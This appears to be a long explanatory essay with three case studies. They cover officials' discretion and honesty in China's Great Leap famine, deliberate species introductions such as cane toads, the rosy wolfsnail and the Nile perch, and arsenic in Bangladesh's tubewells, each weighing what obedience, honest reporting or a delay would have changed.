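An official in a mountain village could ignore an order more safely than one beside a main road. In *Resistance is Futile*, Gooch (2018) used this difference to look for disobedience that nobody would have recorded. He compared rugged and flat districts, 223 in all across 17 provinces, first in provinces whose leaders were keen on the Great Leap and then in the rest.

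Three provincial leaders were especially keen on the Great Leap: Li Jingquan in Sichuan, Wu Zhipu in Henan and Zeng Xisheng in Anhui. In their provinces, the famine killed an average of 8.2 per cent of a district's people. Gooch calculates that if the terrain had been one standard deviation more rugged, the figure would have been 4.7 per cent. Rugged terrain seems to have protected people only in provinces with such leaders. In the other provinces, the same change would have made the death rate slightly higher, perhaps because rugged places were poorer.

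A later version, *Terrain Ruggedness and Limits of Political Repression* (Gooch 2019), estimates that rough terrain saved more than 4.6 million people. That number is much less certain than the pattern behind it. When Gooch's earlier paper measured a province's zeal by the share of grain it took in 1959, the results reversed. Gooch argues that this is a poor measure because it also reflects how much grain the collectors could reach. That is reasonable, but the reversal shows that the results depend heavily on how zeal is measured.

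Gooch also did not observe anyone disobeying. Grain is heavy, and collectors may have left it in the mountains because it was hard to carry out. Gooch cites a study of Wuwei county in Anhui in which communes beside a navigable river lost more grain than those farther away. Officials in both kinds of commune may have been equally obedient.

Adding up the lives saved in this way may also overstate the total. Each province had a quota to fill, so if mountain districts delivered less grain, officials may have taken more from the plains. People in the mountains would still have been better off, but some of the deaths would have happened on the plains instead. The same problem applies to the counties with native leaders.

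Bramall looked for similar patterns among the counties of Sichuan and found none. He reasoned that if the central and provincial governments had controlled events, the most deaths should have occurred in fertile counties with good transport, where grain was easiest to take. If local officials had decided how harshly to apply the orders, there should have been no such pattern. Death rates ranged from 8 to 109 per thousand, and Bramall judged the variation "essentially random". He concluded that local officials' choices had been decisive.

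That is possible, but a random pattern is weak evidence of choice, because it could also come from bad records or unmeasured differences between counties. Gooch's districts were larger than counties, which may have averaged out local errors and made the effect of terrain easier to see. Still, a gap that wide within one province is hard to explain if every county official did exactly what the province ordered.

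### Grain that came back

Some powerful people helped their home regions without changing the quotas. In *Political elites and hometown favoritism in famine-stricken China*, Kung and Zhou traced the birthplaces of 181 members of the Party's Central Committee, senior officials elected in 1956 and 1958, and compared famine deaths in 265 prefectures. They estimated that each additional member born in a prefecture meant about 46,500 fewer deaths there.

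Counties that were home to more committee members seem to have got grain back after the state collected it. In Henan, these counties delivered as much grain as others but received more "resale grain", which the state sold back to the countryside. The effect was strongest for members whose central planning jobs involved moving grain. The members' home areas met their quotas, and officials higher up used their discretion to reduce the harm.

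The result depends on leaving out Changsha, Mao's home prefecture, which had 28 committee members, while the average prefecture had fewer than one, and still suffered badly. When Kung and Zhou included it, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. They suggest that members from Changsha were afraid of looking disloyal to Mao. That is plausible, but they are explaining an exception they had to remove to get the result.

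The estimate is also suspiciously large. If each of the other 153 members had saved 46,500 people, together they would have saved about seven million. Several members often came from the same prefecture and could not all have had the full effect, but even half that number would be a lot to attribute to favours for home towns.

A better-known study of officials' careers, published by James Kung and Shuo Chen in 2011, is no longer safe to use. It argued that provincial leaders with the most to gain from promotion had taken the most grain. The American Political Science Review, which published it, has warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. The journal refers readers to two 2014 studies of the problems: Kung's own *The Emperor Strikes Back* and a critique by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao. Hu and colleagues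 also found fewer deaths in provinces whose leaders could still be promoted, the opposite of what the 2011 article would predict.

The warning also affects part of Meng and colleagues' work, because one of their five measures of a province's zeal for the Great Leap, the size of the 1957 purge, came from Kung and Chen's data. They found that zeal explained very little of a province's death rate once they allowed for its productivity. The other four measures came from elsewhere, and the study's main result, about quotas, does not depend on these measures. But they had usable records for only 17 provinces, so they could easily have missed an effect of zeal that varied from county to county.

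### What an honest official could have changed

Officials in Yingjing and many other places both over-complied and lied. An official who collected the quota but told the truth about the harvest would have been just as obedient and much more honest. How much this would have helped depended on whether anyone higher up would listen.

The best test came in July 1959, when the Party's leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan to review the Great Leap. Many expected to rein it in. Mao had warned Party members in 1957 against following Stalin in taking too much grain from the peasants, and in April 1959 he had written to officials down to the village level, urging them to report yields honestly. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, took the chance to write to Mao privately, praising the Great Leap's achievements before criticising the exaggeration and waste.

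Mao had copies of Peng's letter handed out and treated it as an attack on the Party. Peng lost his post, as did several of his supporters, including the Party secretary of Hunan province. A campaign against "right opportunists" followed, which by common estimates reached more than three million officials and Party members.

Peng had told his superior the truth through a permitted channel, as an obedient and candid official would, and had refused no order. Meng and colleagues write that the state could have collected less grain that autumn if the other leaders had believed Peng's warnings. But many of them doubted that production had fallen. Those who accepted that it might have blamed lax enforcement, so they took news of hunger as a reason to press harder. Officials below them had now seen what happened to a minister and war hero who spoke up, and the heaviest collection of the period began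 three months later.

A single county official who reported the harvest honestly would therefore have achieved little in the autumn of 1959. Suppose the Party secretary of region A reports the true harvest of 200 tons and still hands over the 106 that the planners demand. The people of A have 94 tons left, just as they would if the report were false. If the secretary's superiors think the peasants are hiding grain, they may demand more or appoint somebody harsher. A secretary who quietly delivered 20 tons less would have fed the region, at the risk of being caught, but whoever had to make up the difference would have had less grain.

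Honesty would have done much more good if it had come a year earlier and from many officials. Without the invented harvests of 1958, planners would not have tried to collect a surplus that didn't exist. They might still have set the quotas too high, since they relied on old figures, but the shortage in a place like region A would have been closer to 6 tons than to 22. Mao would also have had fewer reported successes to use against colleagues who doubted the plan.

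Honest reports could also have brought relief sooner. Peasants handed over their grain in October and November 1959, the canteens began to run out of food early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. Checking a harvest through the usual channels took more than a year, so only direct reports of hunger from the counties could have warned Beijing in time. Officials who had announced record crops a few months before could not send such reports without admitting that they had lied.

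The state had grain it could have used for famine relief. It exported more than 4 million tonnes in 1959, up from 1.9 million in 1957. The 1959 exports would have fed about 25 million people for a year at the minimum city ration. The economists Kasahara and Li estimated that excess deaths in 1960 would have been 15 per cent lower if exports in 1959 had stayed at their 1957 level.

The government began to respond in the summer of 1960, when it sent workers back to the farms. In 1961 it shipped large amounts of grain to the countryside, drew on its reserves and started importing food. It also closed the canteens and let families farm small plots again. Officials carried out these orders too, and by the end of the year the famine was over in most of the country. According to Hu and colleagues, the top leaders did not fully understand the scale of the famine until early 1961, because local officials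 were still hiding the deaths.

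## Cane toads and other species introduced on purpose

In 1935, government scientists in Queensland released cane toads to protect the sugar crop from insects. The toads did little to help the crop. They have since spread over more than 1.2 million square kilometres of Australia and poisoned large numbers of the native animals that try to eat them.

The scientists were practising *biological control*, the use of one species to suppress another. The method has caused extinctions, but it has also rid farmers of pests that nothing else could stop, including one in Queensland a few years before the toads arrived.

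### The beetle and the toad

Queensland's farmers had grown sugar cane commercially since the 1860s, and by the 1880s white grubs were seriously damaging the crop. The grubs, which are the larvae of native beetles, kill the cane by eating its roots. Growers pressed the state to set up a Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations in 1900. According to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, the bureau's entomologists worked out the life cycles of several of the beetles and tried insecticides, soil fumigation, fungi and other insects. The remedies that showed promise were too expensive or too hard to get.

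In 1932, sugar scientists from around the world met in Puerto Rico, where Raquel Dexter read a paper on using the cane toad, a large species from Central and South America, to control the island's own cane beetles. Cyril Pemberton, who worked for Hawaii's planters, was so impressed that he took about 150 toads home. Arthur Bell of the Queensland bureau also reported favourably on them.

Reginald Mungomery, a bureau entomologist, knew the risks of biological control. *Unwelcome and unpredictable* (Shine and Phillips, 2014) quotes a warning he published in 1934 that "a false step" could have "most disastrous" consequences for the balance of nature. The next year he went to Honolulu to fetch the toads. On the night of 1 June 1935, he and two colleagues drove around the suburbs and caught 51 female and 51 male toads on people's lawns. According to the Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing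 the cane toad*, 101 arrived alive in Gordonvale, near Cairns, on 22 June. They laid eggs on 1 July, and the bureau released 2,400 toads on 19 August.

The historian Peter Griggs studied the bureau's work in *Entomology in the Service of the State* (2005) and found no evidence that anyone there had tested whether the toads ate the beetles. The bureau had tested its earlier remedies carefully, but it released the toads only eight weeks after they arrived.

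No laboratory work was needed to see the main difficulty. As the toads arrived, a Rockhampton newspaper pointed out that Puerto Rico's beetles flew up to feed at night and returned to the soil every morning, so a toad could catch them as they left or as they returned. Queensland's greyback beetle usually stayed in the trees for about two weeks between leaving the ground and returning to lay its eggs. The article, reprinted in *TOAD ARMY LANDS* (Miller, 2012), concluded that success would depend on how long the beetles spent on the ground, and that only further observation could settle this once the toads were numerous. But entomologists could have timed the beetles without releasing any toads.

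### Froggatt's objection

While waiting in Sydney for a steamer home, Pemberton told Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, about the release. Alarmed, Froggatt published a paper warning that the toad might become "as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus", and asked the federal government to step in.

Almost every other expert disagreed with Froggatt. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* reports that Australia's main scientific body had endorsed the toad, and that eminent scientists called his views "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of "an incurable bias". They had some reason to favour the toad, because the insecticides of the day included arsenic.

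The federal Department of Health nevertheless banned further releases. PestSmart dates the ban to December 1935, but a Sydney newspaper reported cane growers' protests against it on 29 November. By then the bureau had released thousands of young toads around Gordonvale and Innisfail. Queensland's agriculture minister and premier lobbied the prime minister, Joseph Lyons, who overruled the department in 1936. That September the bureau released thousands more.

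Officials went on defending the toad for years. In 1947 Bell, by then the bureau's director, admitted that it had "not been of much use" against cane beetles, but praised it for killing the snakes that ate it. Other officials that year doubted that toads could have reached Brisbane and thought southern Queensland too dry for them to breed much. Mungomery's 1950 history of the bureau's work on insects did not mention the toad.

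### Why it failed and spread

In *A famous failure* (2020), Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown found that sugar production did not rise significantly after the toads' release. They suggest that the toads may even have helped the beetles by eating the ants and poisoning the lizards that preyed on them. Rats and mice that eat cane also became more common, because they can eat toads safely. These explanations are less certain than the production figures. Growers now use pesticides against the beetles.

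The toads themselves did very well. Markula, Csurhes and Hannan-Jones (2025) report in *Pest risk assessment* that a female lays 8,000 to 35,000 eggs once or twice a year. Only about 0.5 per cent of tadpoles survive to maturity, but if nearly all the eggs hatch, one clutch still produces 40 to 175 adults. Toads cannot keep multiplying at that rate where food is running out, and their numbers usually fall some years after they arrive, but there is always more food at the edge of their range.

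Most of the animals that might have kept cane toads in check could not eat them safely. Glands behind a toad's head produce a poison that acts on the heart. Australia has no native toads, so most of its predators have not evolved resistance to the poison, and many die within minutes of eating a toad, according to *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*.

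The invasion has also sped up. Toads advanced about 10 kilometres a year from the 1940s to the 1960s. Particle's *Can drying them out stop the cane toads invasion of WA* gives the current speed as 43 kilometres a year, and DBCA, Western Australia's conservation department, puts it at about 50. Toads at the invasion front have longer legs than those in older populations. The fastest toads reach new ground first and breed with each other there, which makes their offspring faster still.

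Toads entered Western Australia in 2009 and have since colonised the Kimberley, in the state's far north. They could reach the Pilbara, the next region south, by 2041 and threaten 25 native species there, according to Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* (2026). The state hopes to stop them in the dry country between the two regions by using modified water troughs to keep them away from water. The project received its final funding and approval in November 2026, according to 6PR's *Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion* (2026). Toads also travel by truck, often in landscaping supplies. The same month, somebody caught one in Adelaide, according to The Queenslander's *Cane toad’s removal a ‘huge relief’ for southern state* (2026).

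### What happened to the predators

Nobody published a survey of the toad's effects on Australian wildlife until 1975, forty years after the first release. The best evidence on how long the effects last comes from Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads (Rhinella marina)*. They searched 45 sites for two species of large monitor lizard, on foot, by car and with baited cameras. Toads had not yet reached some of the sites and had been at others for up to 80 years.

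Yellow-spotted monitors of the tropical north were far scarcer wherever toads had arrived. Earlier studies had measured falls of more than 90 per cent, and Pettit and colleagues found no sign of recovery at most of the sites, even where toads had been present longest. Lace monitors, which live in the east coast forests, were largely unaffected. One likely reason is that they had other things to eat. Researchers found an average of 1.7 small mammals per survey on the east coast but only 0.14 in the tropics, where cats, farming and changes in bushfire patterns had probably reduced mammal numbers.

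The study compared different places, not the same place over time, so other differences between the sites could explain part of the gap. But researchers have found that yellow-spotted monitors survive better if they learn to avoid toads before the toads arrive, which is strong evidence that toads are killing the monitors.

Other predators show the same uneven pattern. Freshwater crocodiles declined by 45 to 77 per cent in one part of the Northern Territory, but *Taking the bait* cites other populations that hardly changed. Northern quolls, cat-sized marsupials, quickly disappeared from parts of Cape York and Kakadu and have not come back. Some animals gained, such as the pig-nosed turtle. At one Northern Territory site, monitors took about a fifth of its eggs before the toads arrived and none afterwards. In a 16-year survey of a tropical floodplain, *Frogs in the spotlight* found that none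 of the native frogs it tracked had become less common by the end.

A few species are adapting to the toads. In fewer than 23 generations, red-bellied black snakes seem to have become more resistant to the poison and less willing to eat toads. Some crows have learned to eat only the less poisonous parts. Conservation workers teach other predators to avoid toads by leaving out toad meat laced with a chemical that sickens them without killing them. Nobody has shown that the toad has driven any native species to extinction, though it has wiped out some local populations.

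### The rosy wolfsnail

The rosy wolfsnail caused extinctions. It comes from the south-eastern United States and hunts other snails by following their slime trails. Hawaii's agricultural officials released it in 1955 to control the giant African snail, a crop pest that people had carried around the tropics. Officials in French Polynesia released it on Tahiti in 1974 and on the neighbouring island of Moorea in 1977.

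The wolfsnail also ate the islands' native tree snails, which are much smaller than a full-grown African snail and give birth to only one young at a time. The biologists Bryan Clarke, James Murray and Michael Johnson had been studying Moorea's tree snails for years as a good example of how species form. They watched the wolfsnail advance by more than a kilometre a year across the island, which is about 16 kilometres wide. Within about ten years, all seven of Moorea's species in the genus *Partula* had vanished from the wild. According to a survey published in 2003, only five of the 61 tree-snail species in the Society Islands, which include Tahiti and Moorea, still lived there.

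The African snail became rarer in many places after the wolfsnail's release. But it also declined on islands without wolfsnails, so it is unclear whether the predator contributed.

Zoos saved several of the tree snail species by breeding them in captivity and have been returning them to the islands since 2015. In 2024 conservationists found wild-born adults of one species on Moorea. The wolfsnail is still there, though, and most of the lost species have no captive snails to return.

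### The Nile perch

The Nile perch, which can grow to nearly two metres, was a success by the standard of the people who introduced it. Lake Victoria, shared by Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania, had about 500 species of small fish called cichlids, nearly all found nowhere else. British colonial fisheries officers thought these bony fish were of low value and wanted a large predator that would eat them and that people could sell.

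Scientists at the region's fisheries research organisation opposed introducing the perch, and in 1960 one of them, Geoffrey Fryer, published the case against it. By then the fish was probably already in the lake. The ecologist Robert Pringle concluded in a 2005 history that officers of Uganda's Game and Fisheries Department had secretly put perch there in 1954. Official stocking of the fish followed in the early 1960s, when people could argue there was no longer much point in keeping it out.

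The perch remained fairly scarce for about twenty years. In the early 1980s its numbers rose sharply and the cichlids collapsed. Perhaps 200 species disappeared, although nobody knows the exact number because many had never received a scientific name. Sewage and farm runoff also contributed by feeding algae, which clouded the water and used up oxygen in the depths. Many cichlids choose mates by colour, and some species began to interbreed in the murky water. Some cichlids recovered in the 1990s, after heavy fishing had reduced the number of perch.

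Meanwhile, the lake's annual catch rose from roughly 100,000 tonnes in the 1970s to about 500,000 around 1990. Factories on the shore sent perch fillets to Europe, and exports reached hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A fisheries minister could reasonably call the introduction a triumph, despite what a biologist would count as one of the largest vertebrate extinctions of modern times. The results were more mixed for the women who had sun-dried small fish and sold them locally. The perch was too big and oily to sun-dry, so processors smoked or fried it over wood fires, and the best fish went to the factories.

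The fishery benefited many poor people as well as exporters. But those benefits last only as long as the perch do, and perch catches have fallen since their peak, while the cichlid losses are permanent. Introducing the perch was therefore at least a partial catastrophe, even for someone who values the fishery highly.

### The moth that cleared the prickly pear

Ten years before the toads arrived, eastern Australia was losing farmland to prickly pear, a cactus that settlers had brought from the Americas and planted as hedges. By 1925 it covered about 24 million hectares, an area the size of the United Kingdom. About half of that land was so thickly overgrown that it was useless. Farmers dug up the cactus, crushed it and sprayed it with arsenic, but clearing a field often cost more than the field was worth.

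A government board sent entomologists to the Americas to look for insects that ate the cactus. In 1925 one of them, Alan Dodd, sent back about 3,000 eggs of an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, whose caterpillars tunnel through the cactus pads and let in rot. Before releasing the moth, the board's scientists tested whether the caterpillars would eat crops and other plants. The caterpillars needed cactus, and Australia has no native cacti. Workers began spreading the eggs in 1926 and eventually distributed more than two billion. By 1933 most of the dense prickly pear had collapsed, and farmers moved back onto the land.

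The National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads* cites Griggs's suggestion that this success encouraged the sugar bureau to try the toad. If so, the bureau made the mistake Merton described, trusting what had worked before. Scientists had checked that the caterpillar ate only one kind of plant, whereas the toad eats almost anything it can swallow, up to 200 items a night.

The same moth has done harm elsewhere. In 1957 officials released it on the Caribbean island of Nevis, from which it could reach native cacti on other islands. It had arrived in Florida by 1989 and now threatens rare cacti there. Its safety in Australia depended as much on which plants already grew there as on the moth itself.

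### How often releases work, and how often they do harm

Lists of disasters leave out the moth and hundreds of less famous releases, but two worldwide counts include them. Schwarzländer and colleagues (2018) counted living agents, mostly insects, released against weeds up to 2012. Cock and colleagues (2016) counted insects released against insect pests up to 2010.

| | Against weeds | Against insect pests |
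|---|---|---|
| Releases | 1,555 | 6,158 |
| Releases that established | 63% | 33% |
| Releases that gave satisfactory control | not comparable | 10% |
| Target species controlled | 66%, at least to some extent | 29%, satisfactorily |

Insects released to control other insects usually die out. Of those that established themselves, nearly a third controlled the pest.

Serious harm to other species seems to be much rarer. Suckling and Sforza reviewed 512 agents released against weeds and concluded in 2014 that more than 99 per cent had no known significant harmful effect on other plants. An earlier review of about 5,000 releases against insect pests found records of effects on other species in less than 2 per cent. The second figure is weak evidence of safety, because hardly anyone had looked for such effects. People are less likely to notice a native moth becoming rare than a cactus dying.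 Neither count includes vertebrates such as the toad, the perch or the mongooses that planters released to kill rats, and these have some of the worst records.

Testing explains much of the good record against weeds. Since the 1970s, scientists have generally offered a candidate insect the weed's closest relatives first, then more distant ones, to find out which plants it will eat. In 2000, Robert Pemberton, an American entomologist (not the Pemberton who took toads to Hawaii), reviewed 117 agents established in the United States and the Caribbean to see whether such tests would have predicted their harm. Fifteen had attacked native plants, 41 species in total. All but one of those species were close relatives of the target weed, so tests on relatives would have predicted nearly every case.

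A known risk may not stop an introduction if few people value the species it threatens. In the late 1960s, scientists released a European weevil in North America to control weedy thistles, knowing that it could also feed on native thistles. They accepted the risk because few people then thought native thistles worth protecting, and the weevil went on to damage several native species.

Tests on insects that attack other insects became common later, mostly from the 1990s, and scientists now choose more specialised species. Recent releases appear to have done less harm, although they have also had less time to cause any.

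### What a delay or a refusal would have changed

On 18 August 1935 every cane toad in Australia was in the bureau's care at one experiment station. Anyone with the authority to refuse the release could have kept the species out of the wild by having them killed. A year's delay would not have hurt the growers, since the toads did not save their cane. It would have given Froggatt time to publish before the release instead of after it, and the bureau time to watch greyback beetles and feed a few toads to snakes and lizards. Officials did at some point cage toads with hens, which came to no harm, but nobody seems to have run the same test with quolls.

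The delay might still have changed nothing, because the experts who would have judged the results had called Froggatt biased and already had the newspaper's point about the beetles. A rule keeping out new species until tests showed they were safe would have been more reliable than extra time.

Even if Lyons had kept the ban, it probably came too late to do much after the first release, because it covered only new releases and the toads already in the wild could breed. A determined hunt might have worked in the first months, while the toads were still close to a few known ponds. DBCA reports that teams can still wipe out small, isolated populations ahead of the main front.

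Faster execution would have made little difference to how far the toads eventually spread, though the speed of the releases did affect when they reached some places. The sugar industry released them along the coast as far south as Maryborough, about 1,200 kilometres from Cairns. At their early pace of 10 kilometres a year, the toads would have needed more than a century to get there on their own. Obeying the ban could therefore have spared southern Queensland for decades, but it would not have kept the toads out of the Kimberley, because they crossed the north of the continent without human help.

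Officials decided separately whether to release the wolfsnail on each island, so in a slower programme they could have learned from one release before making the next. Nearly twenty years passed between the releases in Hawaii and Tahiti, and biologists had already warned about the threat to Hawaii's native snails, yet officials still released the predator in Tahiti. Even after that, refusing to release it on Moorea in 1977 could have saved that island's snails.

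Obedience would have helped most at Lake Victoria, if it meant waiting for permission. The officers who stocked the lake in 1954 acted before the debate over stocking it was settled, though their superiors in the department may well have told them to. A few fish in a tank are enough to start a population, so a decision not to stock the lake has to bind every agency with access to it.

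## Tubewells and arsenic in Bangladesh

From the 1970s, UNICEF helped Bangladesh sink wells so that people could stop drinking from ponds and rivers that spread cholera and dysentery. Families liked the wells so much that they soon paid for millions more themselves. Tens of millions of people ended up drinking well water contaminated with arsenic, which occurs naturally in the sediment under much of the country.

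Nobody seems to have warned UNICEF about arsenic when the drilling began, although several scientists had warned General Motors about lead before it sold any leaded gasoline. When health agencies later tried to move people off the contaminated wells, some families switched to water with more germs, and children may have died as a result.

### Why Bangladesh drilled

Most of Bangladesh lies on a crowded, low-lying delta where sewage easily gets into ponds and rivers. In Matlab, an area where researchers record every death, diarrhoea caused 26 per cent of all deaths between 1966 and 1977, and 47 per cent of those among children aged one to four. Caldwell, Caldwell and colleagues, who surveyed 3,780 rural households and 9,174 wells, give these figures in *Tubewells and arsenic in Bangladesh* (2002).

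A tubewell is a pipe about five centimetres wide, sunk into the soft ground and topped with a hand pump. Most reach groundwater nearly free of bacteria. According to *Toxic torts* (Atkins, Hassan and Dunn, 2006), UNICEF has paid for up to a million of them since 1972. By the early 1990s, 95 per cent of rural people used tubewells.

By then the programme hardly needed UNICEF. An ordinary well cost about $38, roughly a tenth of an average person's yearly income, and by 2000 families owned 86 per cent of the wells. Half of those surveyed said they had mainly wanted safe water. The rest cared more about convenience and no longer depending on their neighbours, which mattered especially to the women who carried the water.

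Between 1960 and 1996, deaths before the age of five fell from 247 to 112 per 1,000 births. Atkins and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the wells, but Caldwell and colleagues were unsure how much the wells contributed. In the same years, parents learned to treat diarrhoea with a solution of sugar and salts, and more children received vaccines and antibiotics. Most early studies in Matlab found that tubewell users caught cholera and other diarrhoeal diseases about as often as everyone else, perhaps because they still bathed and washed dishes in pond water.

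### A poison nobody could taste

Rivers carried the arsenic down from the mountains on grains of sediment coated with iron minerals. Most researchers favour the explanation that microbes feeding on buried plant matter use up the oxygen underground and then help dissolve the iron coatings, which releases the arsenic into the water. Others have proposed that heavy pumping lowered the water table and let in air, which released arsenic from other minerals. If that were the main cause, the pumps would have created the contamination as well as exposing people to it.

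The contamination is patchy, so one family's well can be dangerous while a neighbour's, sunk to a similar depth, is safe. Wells deeper than about 200 metres usually contain little arsenic, but they cost far more to drill.

Arsenic in water has no colour, smell or taste, and even a small amount can do harm. Bangladesh allows 50 micrograms per litre. An adult who drinks three litres a day at that limit swallows about one gram in 20 years, the weight of a paper clip.

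The first symptoms are usually dark or pale patches of skin and hard lumps on the palms and soles. They typically take about ten years to appear, and skin cancer takes more than twenty. Smith, Lingas and Rahman report in *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (2000) that deaths from internal cancers in northern Chile kept rising for 40 years after the heaviest exposure began.

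Even visible symptoms were easy to miss, because arsenic poisoning can harden the soles of the feet and many farmers already had hard soles from walking barefoot. A rapid survey of 200 villages with contaminated wells found skin damage in 1,802 of 469,424 people, or 0.4 per cent. When doctors examined 1,481 adults in four affected villages, they found it in 430, or 29 per cent. The rapid survey included children, who have fewer symptoms, but it must also have missed many adults.

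### What people could have known

UNICEF's usual defence is that standard groundwater tests did not include arsenic, which Smith and colleagues confirm, and that nobody had found arsenic in geological formations like those in Bangladesh. But the World Health Organization (WHO) had set a limit for arsenic in drinking water in 1958 and tightened it in 1963. This is a case of ignorance in Merton's sense, because the planners did not know about the arsenic, but testing for a poison that WHO already limited would have revealed it.

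Ignorance of the arsenic became harder to excuse in the 1980s. Scientists first suggested in 1978 that wells in West Bengal, the neighbouring Indian state, contained arsenic. The same sediments lie on both sides of the border. In 1983 K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified the first patients, and by 1987 several had come from Bangladesh. American Scientist's *No One Checked* describes repeated warnings by Dipankar Chakraborti, a chemist in Calcutta.

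Officials confirmed the contamination in Bangladesh in 1993. WHO called for an emergency response in 1997, and the government began testing wells across the country in 1999, sixteen years after Saha's first diagnosis.

In 1992, the British Geological Survey tested Bangladeshi groundwater for 31 elements, but not for arsenic. Britain's aid agency had commissioned the work, and the report's title included the words "possible toxicity of groundwater to fish and humans". Binod Sutradhar, a carpenter with painful growths on his hands and feet, sued the Survey's parent body in London in a test case for about 500 villagers.

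The defendants answered that the study was part of an irrigation project and had never certified the water as fit to drink. A High Court judge allowed a trial, but the Court of Appeal stopped it by two votes to one. In 2006 the House of Lords called the claim hopeless. According to a summary by the legal database InforMEA, the judges held that the BGS owed Bangladeshis no duty to test their water and had stated clearly in its report which elements it had looked for. The judgment in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* described the view that testing for arsenic was unnecessary as "the current orthodoxy".

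The ruling settled the question of legal duty but did not show that the orthodoxy was reasonable. According to InforMEA's summary, nobody thought of testing the wells for arsenic until at least 1993, but Caldwell and colleagues report that arsenic had been detected in Bangladeshi wells in 1987.

The villagers' lawyer told The Independent, in *Arsenic victims get legal aid to sue scientists*, that a proper test in 1992 would have revealed the poisoning five years earlier. That estimate is optimistic, because officials had their own positive results in 1993 and still took six years to start testing nationwide.

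### The number of people exposed and the deaths

Smith and colleagues called the arsenic contamination in Bangladesh the "largest poisoning of a population in history". They estimated that between 35 and 77 million people were at risk of drinking contaminated water. This range counts everybody in regions where some wells were contaminated, though people often misread it as the number poisoned.

In 1998 the BGS returned and tested 2,022 samples for arsenic. It found that 35 per cent exceeded the national limit, and estimated that about 21 million people were drinking water above that limit. A fuller report in 2001 raised the estimate to 35 million, according to *Columbia Program Digs Deeper into Arsenic Dilemma*. The scientists had to infer arsenic levels in millions of wells they had not tested. In 2012–13 about 20 million people were still drinking water above the national limit, according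 to *Groundwater arsenic and education attainment in Bangladesh*, and 40 million were drinking water above WHO's stricter limit of 10 micrograms per litre.

The best evidence on deaths comes from Araihazar, near Dhaka, where researchers have followed more than 10,000 adults since 2000. In 2010 Argos and colleagues reported that people exposed to more than 150 micrograms of arsenic per litre of water had died at a rate nearly 70 per cent higher than those exposed to less than 10. They attributed about a fifth of all deaths in the study to arsenic.

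Those estimates may be too high. Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*, point out that Araihazar's cleaner wells are in richer villages, where households owned 42 per cent more assets. Some of the extra deaths could therefore be due to poverty.

A follow-up published in November 2025 partly avoids this problem. It measured arsenic in the urine of 10,977 of the adults to track changes in their exposure, according to HealthDay (2025). Columbia Climate School's *Reducing Arsenic in Drinking Water Cuts Risk of Death* (2025) reports that people whose exposure fell were up to 50 per cent less likely to die of heart disease, cancer and other chronic illnesses than those whose exposure continued. Among people who had not drunk high-arsenic water for at least a decade, death rates returned to those of unexposed people, according to Columbia University's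 *25 Years of Research* (2025).

Both groups in the main comparison had started with high exposure, so the wealth gap between clean and contaminated villages matters less. But the people who changed wells were not chosen at random, and they may have been richer or more careful about their health, which would make the benefit look larger than it was. The result still makes it much more likely that arsenic was killing people in Araihazar, and that adults who could find a safe well benefited from leaving a contaminated one.

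### Red wells, green wells and child deaths

From 1999, workers tested about five million wells. They painted 1.4 million red, for unsafe, and 3.5 million green. About a fifth of the population changed its source of drinking water.

Many people who stopped drinking from a marked well switched to a source that was no better. In Caldwell and colleagues' survey in early 2000, 45 per cent of them had gone back to surface water, 34 per cent used an ordinary tubewell that nobody had marked as dangerous, and 21 per cent used a deep well. Ponds had become dirtier because people had stopped protecting water they no longer drank. Even clean water from a distant well could become contaminated, since families had to store it at home, where children dipped in their hands and cups.

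Buchmann and colleagues tried to measure the effect on children in Barisal, a badly contaminated district in the south. They collected the birth and death records of 12,277 children born between 1980 and 2007 in 162 villages, and tested the shallow well nearest to each home. They then compared changes over time between households with good and bad wells in the same village. Arsenic varies so much over short distances that having a bad well was largely a matter of luck.

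After 2000, the share of children who died before the age of five fell by 5.8 percentage points in households with clean wells, but by only 1.1 points in those with contaminated wells. After adjusting for income, education and other differences, the estimated gap was 5.2 points, with a margin of error from about 1.4 to 8.9 points. This gap made child mortality 46 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. For deaths in the first year of life alone, the difference could have been due to chance.

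Two further results support their explanation. Child deaths did not measurably increase where families had several deep wells within 400 metres, but increased sharply where they had none. Among households with contaminated wells, those with the most arsenic fared no worse than the rest, which is what one would expect if the damage came from giving up the well.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. Diarrhoea caused about a quarter of child deaths in 2000, so diarrhoea would have had to kill nearly three times as many children to raise total child deaths by 46 per cent. Lokuge and colleagues had earlier estimated that abandoning shallow wells would increase a household's risk of diarrhoeal disease by only 20 per cent.

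It is also unclear what the families had been drinking. Nearly half of the households said they had never used any nearby shallow well, though the researchers suspected that people were reluctant to admit using contaminated ones. Caldwell and colleagues found that deep wells already supplied 65 per cent of the water in the wider Barisal region in early 2000. A family that had always used a deep well had no reason to switch, even if the nearest shallow well was contaminated.

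Buchmann and colleagues also found that, after 2000, adults in households with contaminated wells had a 27 per cent higher risk of dying. They attributed this to the change of water source and saw no sign that arsenic had shortened lives. But arsenic takes decades to kill, so people who had started drinking from tubewells around 1980 would have begun dying of it at about the time of the campaign. Arsenic could therefore have caused the higher risk.

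The campaign probably led to some children's deaths, especially where the only alternative was a pond. The 46 per cent figure is too uncertain to apply to the whole country.

### Did the wells save more lives than they cost?

Flanagan, Johnston and Zheng estimated in 2012 that arsenic killed about 24,000 adults a year in Bangladesh whose drinking water exceeded the national limit of 50 micrograms per litre, and perhaps 19,000 more whose water contained between 10 and 50 micrograms. Their total of 43,000 may also be too high, because they relied on studies like the one in Araihazar.

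About 3.5 million babies were born in Bangladesh each year in the 1990s, so the wells would have had to prevent roughly 12 child deaths per 1,000 births to offset 43,000 arsenic deaths a year. Child mortality had fallen by 135 per 1,000 since 1960. If the wells were responsible for even a tenth of that fall, they were preventing more deaths each year than arsenic was causing. They would also have saved many more years of life than were lost, since a child saved from diarrhoea could expect to live for decades and most victims of arsenic die in middle or old age.

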